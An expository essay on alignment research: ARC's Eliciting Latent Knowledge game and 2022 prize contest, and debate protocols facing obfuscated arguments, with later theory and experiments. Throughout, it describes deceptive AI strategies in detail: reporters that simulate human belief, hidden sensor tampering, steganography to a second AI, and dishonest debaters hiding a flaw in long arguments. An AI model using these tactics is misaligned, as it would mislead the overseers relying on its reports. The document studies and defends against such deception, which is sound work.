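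It is harder to argue that the helpers need only discover most of what the predictor knows. The builder wants training data that the translator fits but no bad reporter does. But the breaker can always describe a reporter that knows everything the people and their helpers know and nothing more. This reporter fits all the labels they can produce, so any gap in their knowledge is enough for a counterexample, provided the AI can use the missing knowledge to deceive them. The defender would have to show that training favours the translator for some reason other than the labels.

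### A different question from the one in 2018

Yudkowsky had doubted that a team of aligned helpers would be aligned as a whole, that a weak AI could imitate people closely enough, and that overseers could exclude side effects they had not thought to test for. The ELK round sets these doubts aside by assuming that the helpers are honest. It also assumes that they can do science to some extent, but it makes no assumption about how much computation they need, so that part of the dispute remains. A reader argued in 2018 that people who think for only ten minutes each would spend all of that time catching up with one another. If so, the premise that the helpers need a lot of computation becomes much more likely.

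In 2018 the question was whether amplification could produce capable helpers that anyone should trust. In the ELK round, the question is whether trustworthy helpers would be enough to reveal everything that a model trained by gradient descent knows, even in the worst case and while staying competitive. The breaker won without using any of Yudkowsky's objections, so the win does not vindicate them. Supporters of amplification also cannot cite the report as evidence that the helpers would be honest, because Christiano and colleagues assumed this without arguing for it.

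They still considered amplification useful in practice. Given a powerful AI and little time to prepare, they would push amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling as far as possible to improve human understanding. They would also train many different reporters and distrust a plan if any of them reported tampering. They thought better-informed people might have a good chance of catching many bad reporters, especially with deliberately tricky test cases. Some optimists they had spoken to went further, hoping such techniques could keep weaker AIs safe for long enough to help solve the problem for stronger ones.

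### Letting people adopt the best model

If gradient descent finds knowledge more efficiently than science does, people might use it to improve their own understanding of the world. The builder's fourth strategy is therefore imitative generalization. In the SmartVault, this means searching for the change to the human Bayes net that would most improve people's forecasts. To make the search practical, a model learns to predict what people would forecast after adopting any given change. The search may use as much computation as training the benchmark would. The operator adopts the resulting net, uses it to run the vault, and labels the clips. If all goes well, she now understands the other 40 facts too, and the reporter limited to 60 gets her new clips wrong. Christiano and colleagues consider this strategy even more speculative than amplification, but they again assume the technical difficulties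 can be overcome.

The breaker replies that the best net may not represent diamonds at all. The builder hopes that the search will add nodes about transistors and leave the nodes for "diamond" and "robber" alone. In the worst case, the search discards those nodes, or keeps their names but changes what they mean, which could be worse if nobody noticed. The operator can then predict the video very well but cannot tell whether the diamond is in the room. This is an ontology mismatch, a difference between the concepts that two models use to describe the world. Another example is Christiano's earlier story in which people could track the atoms of Alice and Bob without knowing what the two were doing. When ARC announced the report, it said the core difficulty was mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

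An AI's concepts can also be higher-level than human ones. It might make long-range forecasts from principles of sociology that never refer to what any individual wants or believes. Christiano and colleagues worried most about messy cases, in which the AI's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than human ones and people might not recognize them as concepts at all. They pointed out that researchers who look inside large language models find some structures they can identify and many they can't. Christiano and colleagues did not claim to know whether these models nevertheless think mostly in human terms.

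They did not regard the mismatch as hopeless, because people can study a net that they could not have discovered. They imagined that humanity lives in a simulation, and that aliens hand over its code and a program that turns the simulation into video. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the rules from inside. With the code and a video of themselves, people might find out in a few years which parts of the code correspond to tables and people. Once they found the right correspondence, it might be obvious that it was right.

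This gives the defender of amplification another reply to the argument about how much work it requires. Honest helpers who are allowed to examine the predictor do not have to rediscover everything it has learned, and understanding a finished net may take much less work than finding one. But the reply is incomplete unless the builder can explain how they would recognize a correct correspondence for any net the breaker might describe. Christiano and colleagues wanted a procedure that a team of people, or a tree of amplified helpers, could carry out given enough time, even if nobody could run it in practice, but they had none. Without such a procedure, the helpers have a net that makes excellent predictions but no reliable way to get information about the diamond from it, which is the problem the reporter was meant to solve.

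### Penalties for the human simulator

Better labels were not enough, so the builder looks for another difference between the two reporters that training could penalize, such as complexity. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones. If the mapping is simpler than the model, a penalty on complexity will favour the translator.

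The breaker makes the predictor larger while the human model stays the same size, but the dictionary may grow without obvious limit. Christiano and colleagues work through an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. Its human observers see only how many cells are alive in large blocks, and explain the changing totals by objects that move, flicker or stay still. The translator must store the exact pattern of cells in each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The simulator needs only the observers' rules about how objects behave, which grow more slowly. Once the patterns are large enough, the simulator can be simpler than the translator, and the penalty then selects the wrong reporter.

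The builder's next candidate is computation time. The simulator must reason through the human net to answer even one question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. The breaker can again enlarge the predictor, perhaps to 10¹³ nodes, so that even a lookup involves many of them. It is not clear that this is enough for the breaker to win, because the simulator has to reason as well as it can and some of the problems may be extremely hard. The translator can reuse the predictor's solutions to them.

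The breaker therefore argues that the training questions may not include the right kind of hard problem. An encrypted message, for instance, is hard to read, but the predictor may not be able to read it either, and then the translator has no solution to reuse. To win, the builder would need questions that the predictor has already done the work to answer and that the simulator could answer only slowly. There would also have to be no other, easier way to speed up the simulator. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out such a dataset. They thought this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones and listed the idea for further research.

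They at first thought the hard part was finding any training objective that favors the translator. By the end of the report, several of their penalties seemed to do this in the simplest cases, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty. They also thought nobody had yet described a counterexample that cleanly captured such a difficulty. Christiano put the chance that the problem can be solved in the worst case at perhaps 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent.

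## The 2022 prize contest and its judges

In January 2022 ARC opened the game to the public and offered cash prizes for good moves. Until then, the builder and breaker had mostly been colleagues with similar intuitions about which stories were plausible. The contest tested whether strangers could learn the rules from a written report and whether they would accept ARC's judgments of their ideas.

Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) that the contest existed mostly to find people to hire. ARC then consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu. Karnofsky expected most players to spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules. But he thought the game suited newcomers, because they only had to make one plausible move and the report gave several examples.

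### What won a prize

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* required entrants to propose a training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had published, so that the breaker "would need to specify something new about the test case" to defeat it. An entry could win a prize even if the breaker then defeated it with a new counterexample.

ARC listed the features that a breaker could already use, such as a very large predictor, a human simulator that needed little computation, and tampering that no later action could reveal. It advised anyone who proposed a penalty to work out at least one case that had all these features and in which the penalty favoured the translator. ARC also suspected that better training data alone could not solve the problem, and it held entries that relied only on better data to a higher standard than entries that used the model's internals.

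ARC offered $5,000 for any entry that cleared the bar, and $50,000 for a proposal it had not considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. It offered sums in between for promising ideas it already knew and for new counterexamples, so outsiders could also earn money as breakers. The bar could rise during the contest. If several people sent in similar ideas, ARC might post the idea with a counterexample that later entries would also have to handle. It had already paid David Dalrymple, Ramana Kumar, John Maxwell and Yonadav Shavit a total of $11,000 for earlier proposals, and added the relevant counterexamples to the list.

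ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 distinct proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in awards. Karnofsky's proposals would have earned another $15,000, but his seat on the board made him ineligible. ARC had received 197 proposals by the time the contest closed in mid-February. Its *ELK prize results* reports that ARC awarded no $50,000 prizes but gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

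### More sensors and more experiments

Several people had thought of catching the AI with a sensor it was not trained to predict. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, which preceded the contest, describes a version in which the developers train the predictor on one set of cameras, but the people who label the clips also see footage from a second set. A trick that works on the first set may be visible on the second. The breaker answers with a reporter that predicts the readings of every sensor and gives the conclusion a person would draw from all of them. This need not take much more computation, because the AI may detect the extra cameras or infer their locations from the developers' past behaviour.

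The builder could instead investigate afterwards by asking another AI to design an experiment that would show something is wrong, such as an X-ray of the room. But the experiment might tamper with the sensors and produce evidence of a theft that never happened. The builder might therefore distrust the vault only if a short experiment makes it look suspicious.

In ARC's counterexample to this, an AI spends 10*N* + 100 steps on tampering, and *N* further steps undo its work. Ten steps are enough to expose 200 steps of tampering, but exposing 3,100 steps (a larger figure than ARC's own) takes 300. An experiment in an untouched vault could produce suspicious evidence in 200 steps by tampering from scratch, so the thoroughly corrupted vault looks safer than the untouched one.

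Another hope was that hidden tampering would resemble visible tampering, so that people could recognize it even if they did not understand it. ARC imagined an AI that first installs a device that cuts its own power unless the AI's next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. If any one of those actions is changed, no tampering occurs, so people have no visible version to compare with the hidden one.

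ARC did not think anyone had particularly expected these proposals to survive every counterexample.

### Answers that another AI can use

The most popular prize-winning strategy was to reward the reporter for being useful to a second AI. ARC credits it to sixteen people or teams, more than all the other winning strategies combined. For example, the second AI might have to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. Victoria Krakovna's version, developed with Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar in *ELK contest submission*, makes the model rely on the reporter's output for its predictions. They argued that a human simulator would lose more of the model's information than a direct translator would.

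The breaker first replies that the reporter can use steganography, which means hiding a message inside an innocent one. By varying its phrasing without changing the meaning, the reporter can send the second AI a great deal of information that people do not notice. It can also encode information in its answers to questions that people are unsure about. ARC thought such channels were essentially always available, and gave only honorable mentions to entries that failed in this way.

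Other entrants restricted the reporter to a small set of possible answers and required the answers to be consistent with one another. The breaker then needs facts that the reporter can invent without contradicting itself, such as events on the dark side of the moon, which have no effect on the vault. The builder can exclude irrelevant questions, but when people suspect tampering, many relevant facts are also uncertain, including whether any tampering took place. The reporter could choose among the possible stories according to the message it needs to send. ARC called this "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world" and awarded prizes to the entries that forced the breaker to make it.

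One entrant was not convinced, and responds in *ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts* that if developers trained several models this way, the models would probably all converge on the ordinary meanings of words. That prediction may be right, but the rules require the builder to show that the models could not settle on a code. A related idea is to train many reporters and select those that agree. ARC replied that agreement helps only if some of the reporters are already direct translators, and that if training favors a particular human simulator, that simulator will tend to benefit more.

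### Answers that should not jump

Sam Marks, who won the largest award of the first round ($20,000), proposed that the reporter's answers should change smoothly. Suppose a robber raises a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and less each time until, on the tenth, it goes up entirely between two frames. A direct translator describes the ninth and tenth attempts in almost the same way, because the events are almost the same. A human simulator reports a theft on each of the first nine attempts and a safe diamond on the tenth. The developers could therefore penalize a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state has changed only a little.

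ARC replied that the predictor might store its knowledge as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" changes such a list very little but can reverse the facts it describes. An honest reporter's answers would then have to change abruptly, while a human simulator's might change more smoothly. The developers could ask for a smoother way of representing the world, but it is unclear whether one always exists. Even in ordinary physics, a gradual change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change where it is a few seconds later. ARC had not found a definition of smoothness that favours the honest reporter, but did not claim that none exists.

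It had similar replies to three other prize-winning strategies:

| Strategy | Why it might favour an honest reporter | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter reads | The translator needs facts about the diamond, while the simulator needs the predicted video | A smaller part of the predictor may reveal what people will believe than what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | Compression may discard the details needed to guess what people will believe | The best compression may itself simulate a human and keep only what that person would believe |
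| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A small update may be enough to keep an honest reporter honest | The predictor may add a completely different way of predicting, for which a simulator is the simplest reporter |

ARC was least sure of its reply to compression. Finding the best compression may require too much computation, but ARC thought the strategy did seem to make a bad reporter's job harder. The usual objection to limiting what the reporter reads was very similar to one already in the original report. ARC described the two as "not technically the same counterexample, although they have identical structure", and was unsure whether an entry that proposed such a limit deserved a prize. It seldom had to decide, because most of the entries included something else that required a more complex reply. One participant took a week off work for the contest and produced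 a proposal that escaped the report's counterexamples but failed against a closely analogous one.

### Neuroscientists who think of nothing

The discussion under the contest announcement shows how ARC handled disagreement. One participant had submitted a rough idea for making the predictor think in human concepts. A model would score higher if people studying its internals, which he called "digital neuroscience", found the work easier and discovered more interesting things. A model with recognizable neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors would therefore score higher than one whose neurons nobody could interpret.

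Cotra and Xu answered that such a predictor might be uncompetitive, since the most efficient concepts might be alien ones. The participant asked why this did not rule out every proposal, since they all push the model away from a simulator that needs little compute and towards a translator that needs more. The answer was that a more demanding reporter adds relatively little to the total. If training the reporter takes a tenth as much compute as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's compute adds only another tenth, whereas forcing the predictor to use human concepts could deprive it of whatever makes it efficient.

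Another reply, apparently from Christiano, addressed the scoring. If the score depends on how many interesting things people find, training will produce neurons designed to look interesting. If the developers rely on the neuroscientists' ingenuity, the counterexample is that "they don't think of anything clever". He accepted that the proposal might work if the neuroscientists were good enough, but thought its success would then depend mostly on their progress in understanding models.

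His first point is a break because it describes a bad result that a specific scoring rule would reward. In his second, he refuses to credit a step that nobody has specified. He doesn't describe a bad reporter or a false answer, or give any reason to think that the neuroscientists would fail. ARC could hardly have ruled otherwise, because a builder who may assume that somebody will have the right idea can win every round. But the accurate verdict is that the proposal was incomplete, and the game counts an unfinished research programme as a loss for the builder, just as it does a refuted algorithm.

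ARC had been more generous in the amplification round, where it could assume the builder had honest helpers and still win. It had no similar argument against very good neuroscientists.

### Other disputed verdicts

Another participant suggested training the reporter against a series of evaluators, from a first that is easy to fool to a hundredth that is as capable as a human, with a severe penalty each time the reporter deceives one. The participant hoped it would learn never to deceive anybody. A defender of ARC's position replied that it might learn to answer as the hundredth evaluator would, and so repeat that evaluator's mistakes. The participant asked how the reporter could simulate an evaluator it had not met. The defender replied that the breaker can say that gradient descent happens to find this ability more easily than honest translation. In the worst case, training might as well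 draw reporters at random and keep the first with a perfect score, so the builder needs a good argument that it will not draw the simulator.

This follows the rules and is less arbitrary than it sounds, because nobody can show the reporter how to translate honestly either. Training has to produce both abilities without ever demonstrating them directly.

A more technical dispute ended less decisively. One of the report's strategies is to ask the reporter about many related situations and penalize inconsistent answers. ARC's breaker had described a dishonest reporter that uses an intermediate model, perhaps twice the size of the human model, to correct inconsistencies that would expose it. The predictor might be a trillion times the size of the human model, so consulting the intermediate model many times would still take relatively little compute.

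A critic argued that the intermediate model would not understand the predictor's most exotic tricks, so the dishonest reporter would fail the consistency checks on them and a suitable penalty should favour the translator. ARC's side answered that even a vague guess would correct most of the suspicious correlations, and that the dishonest reporter would make up for the rest by being faster and simpler. The critic then asked whether ARC would have any counterexample to a check that always gave the translator the lowest expected penalty. ARC's side, now less certain, replied that it would not be clear how to extend the existing counterexample, though it could probably be done.

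### Amplification without the spending limit

Many entrants proposed using AI assistants to improve the labels, or debates to expose misleading answers, although the original report had rejected this family of strategies. ARC explained that by "human simulator" it meant a model of the end result of the whole process, in which AI helps people train another AI, which helps them train the next. It conceded that such a simulator might be too slow or complex for training to select it, or might answer every question correctly. A builder would need a new argument to establish either.

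A commenter asked whether ARC would consider the problem solved if developers could use unlimited computation, since the breaker's case against amplification had relied on a limit on computation. ARC replied that amplification would probably still fail, but that the counterexamples become weirder. It is unclear whether HCH, the unlimited tree of human consultants, would ever work out all of science. Even if it did, agents with their own aims might arise inside it and take over. ARC called these counterexamples "a bit of a mess" and expressed interest in crisper ones. Both worries resemble Yudkowsky's in 2018, and ARC still had no cleaner version of them in 2022.

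### Rule-maker, breaker and judge

ARC wrote the rules, played the breaker and decided who had won. It warned in the contest announcement that prizes were at its discretion and that the rules were not fully precise. In the results, ARC acknowledged "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and said it had no doubt made plenty of mistakes. It apologized for these but did not plan to correct them because it lacked the time.

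In open cryptanalysis, anyone can run a published attack, but a reader of ARC's counterexamples can check only the reasoning. Anyone can easily confirm that inserting "not" reverses a sentence, but nobody can measure whether a human simulator would be simpler than a translator for a predictor that nobody has built. Outsiders also could not check whether a counterexample was new enough, or an assumption pessimistic enough, to justify a prize. ARC described the main families, which covered about 90 per cent of the submissions, but left entrants to publish their own proposals, so most of the individual rejections cannot be reviewed.

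The conflict of interest was milder than this suggests, because ARC was looking for talent and had little to gain from unfair rejections. An independent panel might have made the awards more consistent, but it would have had no better way to find out what gradient descent would do in the disputed cases and would have relied on its own sense of what is plausible.

ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries and by how much they converged. Several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, though it did not say which. Most explored approaches ARC had already considered, which is good evidence that the game's rules can be taught. It is weaker evidence that the verdicts are right, because everyone had read the same report with the same worked examples. Some entrants also drew on each other's ideas. One prize-winner commented under *ELK First Round Contest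 Winners* that he would have been half as likely to have his idea without an earlier remark by another entrant, Scott Viteri, and suggested that ARC give Viteri a quarter of the money.

The prizes rewarded people who understood the game well enough to challenge the breaker. Karnofsky estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest. He said he had no solution that excited him but now understood the report well enough to nitpick it. An ARC staff member expected many existing alignment researchers to produce a decent proposal in less than an hour. Winning a prize did not mean solving the problem, and ARC published a counterexample to every prize-winning strategy it described.

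## Debate and obfuscated arguments: a failure found by experiment

Debate is easier to test than ARC's counterexamples, because people can play the debaters before any AI is good enough to do so. Barnes and Christiano tried this and fixed one problem after another until they reached a failure they could not fix (*Debate update*, 2020).

### Physics questions before lay judges

In the experiments, two people argued for opposing answers to a physics question, and a judge who knew less physics chose between them. The first judges came from Positly, which recruits participants for online studies. They judged poorly, partly because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. Barnes and Christiano then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one problem wrong on a physics quiz much easier than the debates. The physics requirement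 excluded people who might have known the answer without hearing the debate.

Dishonest debaters found many ways to mislead the judges or stall, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them:

| Tactic | New rule |
|---|---|
| Dodge questions and steer away from weak points | Each side states explicit claims and objections, and one disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round |
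| Make true claims that together give a false impression | The debaters may also argue about which answer the claims support |
| Use a vague word and choose its meaning later | The opponent may question a copy of the debater that does not know how the debate continued |
| Return to the same question indefinitely | A debater must pay points to choose where the debate goes next |

Nobody can copy a human debater, so the questions went to a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. This gave debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they meant.

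Probabilities needed a separate rule because counting wins rewards exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99 per cent. The claim turns out true 98 times in 100, and each time the dishonest debater's answer looks better. Barnes and Christiano therefore replaced win-counting with a scoring rule that penalizes confident errors so heavily that honest debaters do better on average.

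This was the design-break-patch cycle, but it gave debate a detailed set of written rules, and the next failure survived all of them.

### One bad step in a thousand

A dishonest debater can construct a long argument for a false conclusion without knowing where the argument goes wrong. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain an error, but can only say that each step has a small chance of containing it. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

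They give a recipe for making an obfuscated argument. The debater picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about equally likely to be true or false if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both claims in the same way.

A version in formal logic shows why this works. Any claim X can be split into two parts, "B implies X" and "if B implies X, then X", where B is a statement that neither debater can settle. Both parts are true if X is true, but if X is false, exactly one part is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. After ten rounds of splitting, a false claim has become 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

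Now take an argument of 1,000 steps that needs every step to be correct. Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that the argument is sound and that it has exactly one flaw. The judge checks one step at random and finds it correct. This always happens with a sound argument, but it also happens 999 times in 1,000 with the flawed one. After *n* correct steps, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the argument is sound as 1 / (2 − *n*/1,000):

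| Steps checked, all correct | Probability that the argument is sound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 50.025% |
| 100 | 52.6% |
| 500 | 66.7% |
| 900 | 90.9% |

The honest debater could find the flaw in ten choices if it could always tell which half of the remaining steps contained it. Debate's designers had hoped for something like this. If the debater can't tell, a debate that examines one step exposes the liar only once in 1,000 attempts, so an AI in training has very little reason to stop lying.

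The problem is much milder if a few errors do not matter. If the conclusion fails only when at least 200 of the 1,000 steps are wrong, twenty random checks would find a wrong step in a failed argument about 99 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted with arguments that are either small or robust in this way, but they thought many important decisions have no such argument.

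The judge cannot reject every long, fragile argument, because honest debaters may need them too. One honest argument about physics already had about 30 claims with less than half of its tree written out. Judges often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a final claim to side with the honest debater, a requirement that Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

Barnes and Christiano also illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a number of more than 600 digits that is extremely hard to factor. A fast test shows that it has prime factors smaller than itself. The dishonest debater claims that it has none below some number and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to make progress on factoring RSA-2048 to know which. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to succeed, because the honest debater could explain to the judge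 that factoring is hard. The physics arguments had no such obvious giveaway. As far as they could tell, they could construct such an argument for every question they had been studying, including problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

They published several of these arguments so readers could search for the flaws. But they did not report how often the tactic defeated a judge, and when a commenter asked whether other experts could find the flaws, Barnes answered that they had not tested this systematically. The tactic was less clearly helpful in free-form debates, because a dishonest debater already had so many others. The experiments are good evidence that people can make obfuscated arguments, but weaker evidence about how often such arguments would decide a debate.

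### A limit on computation

The original theorem about debate, which covers every problem in PSPACE, assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and so would find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano had used cross-examination to extend the result to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long, but they kept the same assumption. They had hoped that a real AI debater, despite its limited computing power, could use clever ways of representing a problem to work through an argument far too long to write out.

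Barnes and Christiano now thought this too optimistic. They argued that if the debaters can compute only for polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class where a prover writes down a complete proof short enough for a fast judge, who may use random numbers, to check. A commenter suggested that both debaters write out their whole arguments in advance and quote from each other's. Barnes replied that this works only for arguments short enough to write out, so it gives MA, not PSPACE.

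Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might require impossible amounts of computation. The experiment showed that ordinary people could easily create debates with this problem in plain English. Experts often know an answer through concepts learned from experience, and those concepts may not help them find an error in an argument that a layperson can follow. An expert may correctly sense that an approach to a problem is messy but have no way to prove it to the judge.

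Barnes thought amplification had an equivalent problem. A tree of helpers may divide a question into sub-questions that the model cannot answer, and people cannot always tell this tree from a good one without unpacking all of it. Christiano gave Shah much the same reason in 2021 for his doubts about learning inside the tree.

### Writing out the whole argument

Irving helped to develop the first formal response. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, a paper first released in 2023, designed debates in which the honest side never needs unlimited computation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a post about this work, compares the aim to the provable guarantees of cryptography. The basic protocol is short:

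1. One debater writes out every step of the solution and predicts what a human would say wherever a step calls for human judgement.
2. The other debater points to one step that it claims is wrong.
3. A human checks that step, and the result decides the debate.

The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even if the opponent uses far more. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the solution is. For instance, if the AIs draft a contract, a human rater reads only a fixed number of sentences. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* extends the result to human judgements that vary at random. Its authors also wrote a version of that theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

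This protocol avoids obfuscated arguments because it doesn't use recursion. The debater must write the entire argument in steps that a human can judge, which may be impractical when the AI has learned a much shorter solution. Suppose the AI's solution has 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 simpler steps to justify to a human, so the full argument has a million steps. A recursive debate would write out the AI's 1,000 steps and then unpack only the disputed one, for a total of 2,000. But if exactly one of the original steps is wrong and neither debater knows which, the honest debater has to unpack them all, which brings the total back to about a million.

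The 2024 post proposes letting the second debater test whether the first can solve the kind of problem its argument relies on. In the factoring case, the second debater could multiply two large primes and ask the first for the factors. The second already knows the answer, so it can expose a bluff. The post gives examples where this approach works and others where it fails.

### Probabilities instead of objections

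Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to recursion but no longer required anyone to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, makes an argument, and the estimator, Bob, says how likely each part is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small opening reward if a random draw from Bob's probability agrees with her answer.
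2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then divides the claim into a small number of subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A trusted random draw from these probabilities assigns each subclaim a value, true or false, and a fixed procedure works out whether the original claim follows. The result is compared with Bob's earlier probability. If they differ in the direction Alice named, she gains points in proportion to the difference and Bob loses the same number. If they differ in the other direction, she pays him.
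5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, of which exactly one is false, and neither player knows which. Bob can give each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true while still holding that the claim as a whole is false. Alice must then choose a subclaim and bet against his estimate. If she bets that 90 per cent is too low, and a human then judges the subclaim, she gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points one time in ten. On average she gains nothing, and she does no better by betting that 90 per cent is too high. Because Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, she can't profit from Bob's ignorance of its location, which lost him the debate in the earlier kind of debate.

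If Alice knows something that Bob has missed, he needs to be able to learn it from her. The theorem allows Bob to consult Alice's strategy while he forms his estimates. In the comments under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), one of the authors explained that the two players should be the same model or similar ones. If Alice were much stronger, she might make arguments that Bob could not defend against.

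### What the theorem guarantees

Let *d* be the depth of the debate, and let ρ measure how fragile Alice's argument is. The theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness.** If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is not too fragile, an honest strategy earns her at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, however powerful Bob is.
- **Soundness.** Against any strategy Alice might use, Bob has one that limits her average reward to at most *p*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η, where *p* is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is an error that Bob can reduce by using more computation.

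If Alice is right on 60 per cent of questions, she can therefore expect at most 60 per cent of the honest reward, apart from that error. Training that maximizes her reward should push her towards correct answers.

The computation Bob needs grows in proportion to *q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*² / η², where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split and *n* is the length of the question. He needs only moderately more than Alice when *q* is small. The factor 2^(3*q*) rises from 64 with two subclaims to more than a billion with ten.

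Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable Bob exists by describing a procedure for constructing him, but the procedure cannot be run because each step requires the true answers. They hope that ordinary training will find a similar strategy, but the theorem does not establish this. Its guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still reward a wrong answer in a particular debate. This is weaker than the worst-case standard of ARC's game, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues believe an average-case analysis is necessary here.

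### Arguments that survive small errors

The completeness half depends on an assumption called stability. Suppose each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related.

For example, suppose that 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies support it. The claim fails if about 100 of the 400 are wrong. If a random quarter of the 400 are wrong, each has a 25 per cent chance of error, but the majority is certain to disappear. An error of ¼ in each part can thus produce an error of 1 in the conclusion, so ρ is 4.

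In a chain of reasoning, by contrast, the conclusion needs all *q* subclaims, so one random failure defeats it, but each subclaim has only a 1/*q* chance of being the one that fails. So ρ equals *q*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, compared with *q*ᵈ for a simple recursive debate. Splitting the 1,000-step argument in half ten times gives about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, for both. For this kind of argument, the new protocol is no more efficient than choosing steps at random.

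Mathematical proofs often have this form, and an honest Alice who has only such an argument may lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol cannot distinguish true arguments of this kind from false ones. They say the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, since the soundness result holds without it. They also think people should distrust an argument that depends on the exact combination of many imprecise judgements. For mathematics, they suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs and use prover-estimator debate for the less exact claims.

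Commenters questioned how many useful arguments meet the 2025 definition. One gave the example of asking whether the largest human is male. If men and women were almost equally likely to be the larger of a random pair, a tiny change in the estimated probability could reverse the answer. Another thought the definition excluded any argument in which errors accumulate.

The definition also mistakenly used conditional probabilities (the chance of one subclaim given others), which made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it by using the separate probability of each subclaim. They are now co-authors, and a footnote in the July 2026 version acknowledges the mistake. Because the theorem was stated precisely, settling the dispute did not require anyone to judge what was plausible.

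### Tests with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models, the smallest with about a billion parameters, to play prover and estimator. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, and larger commercial models judged the final claims. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, so that the estimator could adapt to the prover as the theory requires.

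Neither player clearly learned its role. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Larger models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, did little better, although the largest trained for four days. In one transcript, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator kept giving probabilities near one half.

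Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way language models learn. But the prover's behaviour barely changed during training, so the results may show only that it did not learn to play. They do not regard the results as a refutation of prover-estimator debate. Their debates were shallow, and they left measuring obfuscation for a later test with models that can learn the game.

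Simpler forms of debate have had better results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, compares debate with training a single model directly on an AI judge's ratings of its answers to mathematics problems. Under direct training, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's true accuracy peaked early and then fell. Debate reduced this problem. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debates about code, logic and mathematics helped a weak judge more than consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer, but only if the judge was capable enough to begin with.

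These results support debate as a training method, but they do not show that it can handle obfuscated arguments. Competition between debaters can improve accuracy on problems whose flaws a good critic can find. In the 2025 discussion, a reply, apparently from Irving, said that experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect the problem. Barnes wanted well-trained human judges and a higher standard, requiring debate to give the right answer very reliably rather than just beat a baseline.

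### A safety case with a missing part

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has made obfuscated arguments part of its research plan. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving, lists what developers would have to establish before they could rely on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting.

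A summary of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists four ingredients for a training signal that rewards the right behaviour: debate, a guarantee that training explores enough strategies, good human input, and a solution to obfuscated arguments. Developers would also need to keep training the system while it is in use. The argument covers only low-stakes settings, where no single mistake is a disaster. Buhl and her co-authors conclude that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques".

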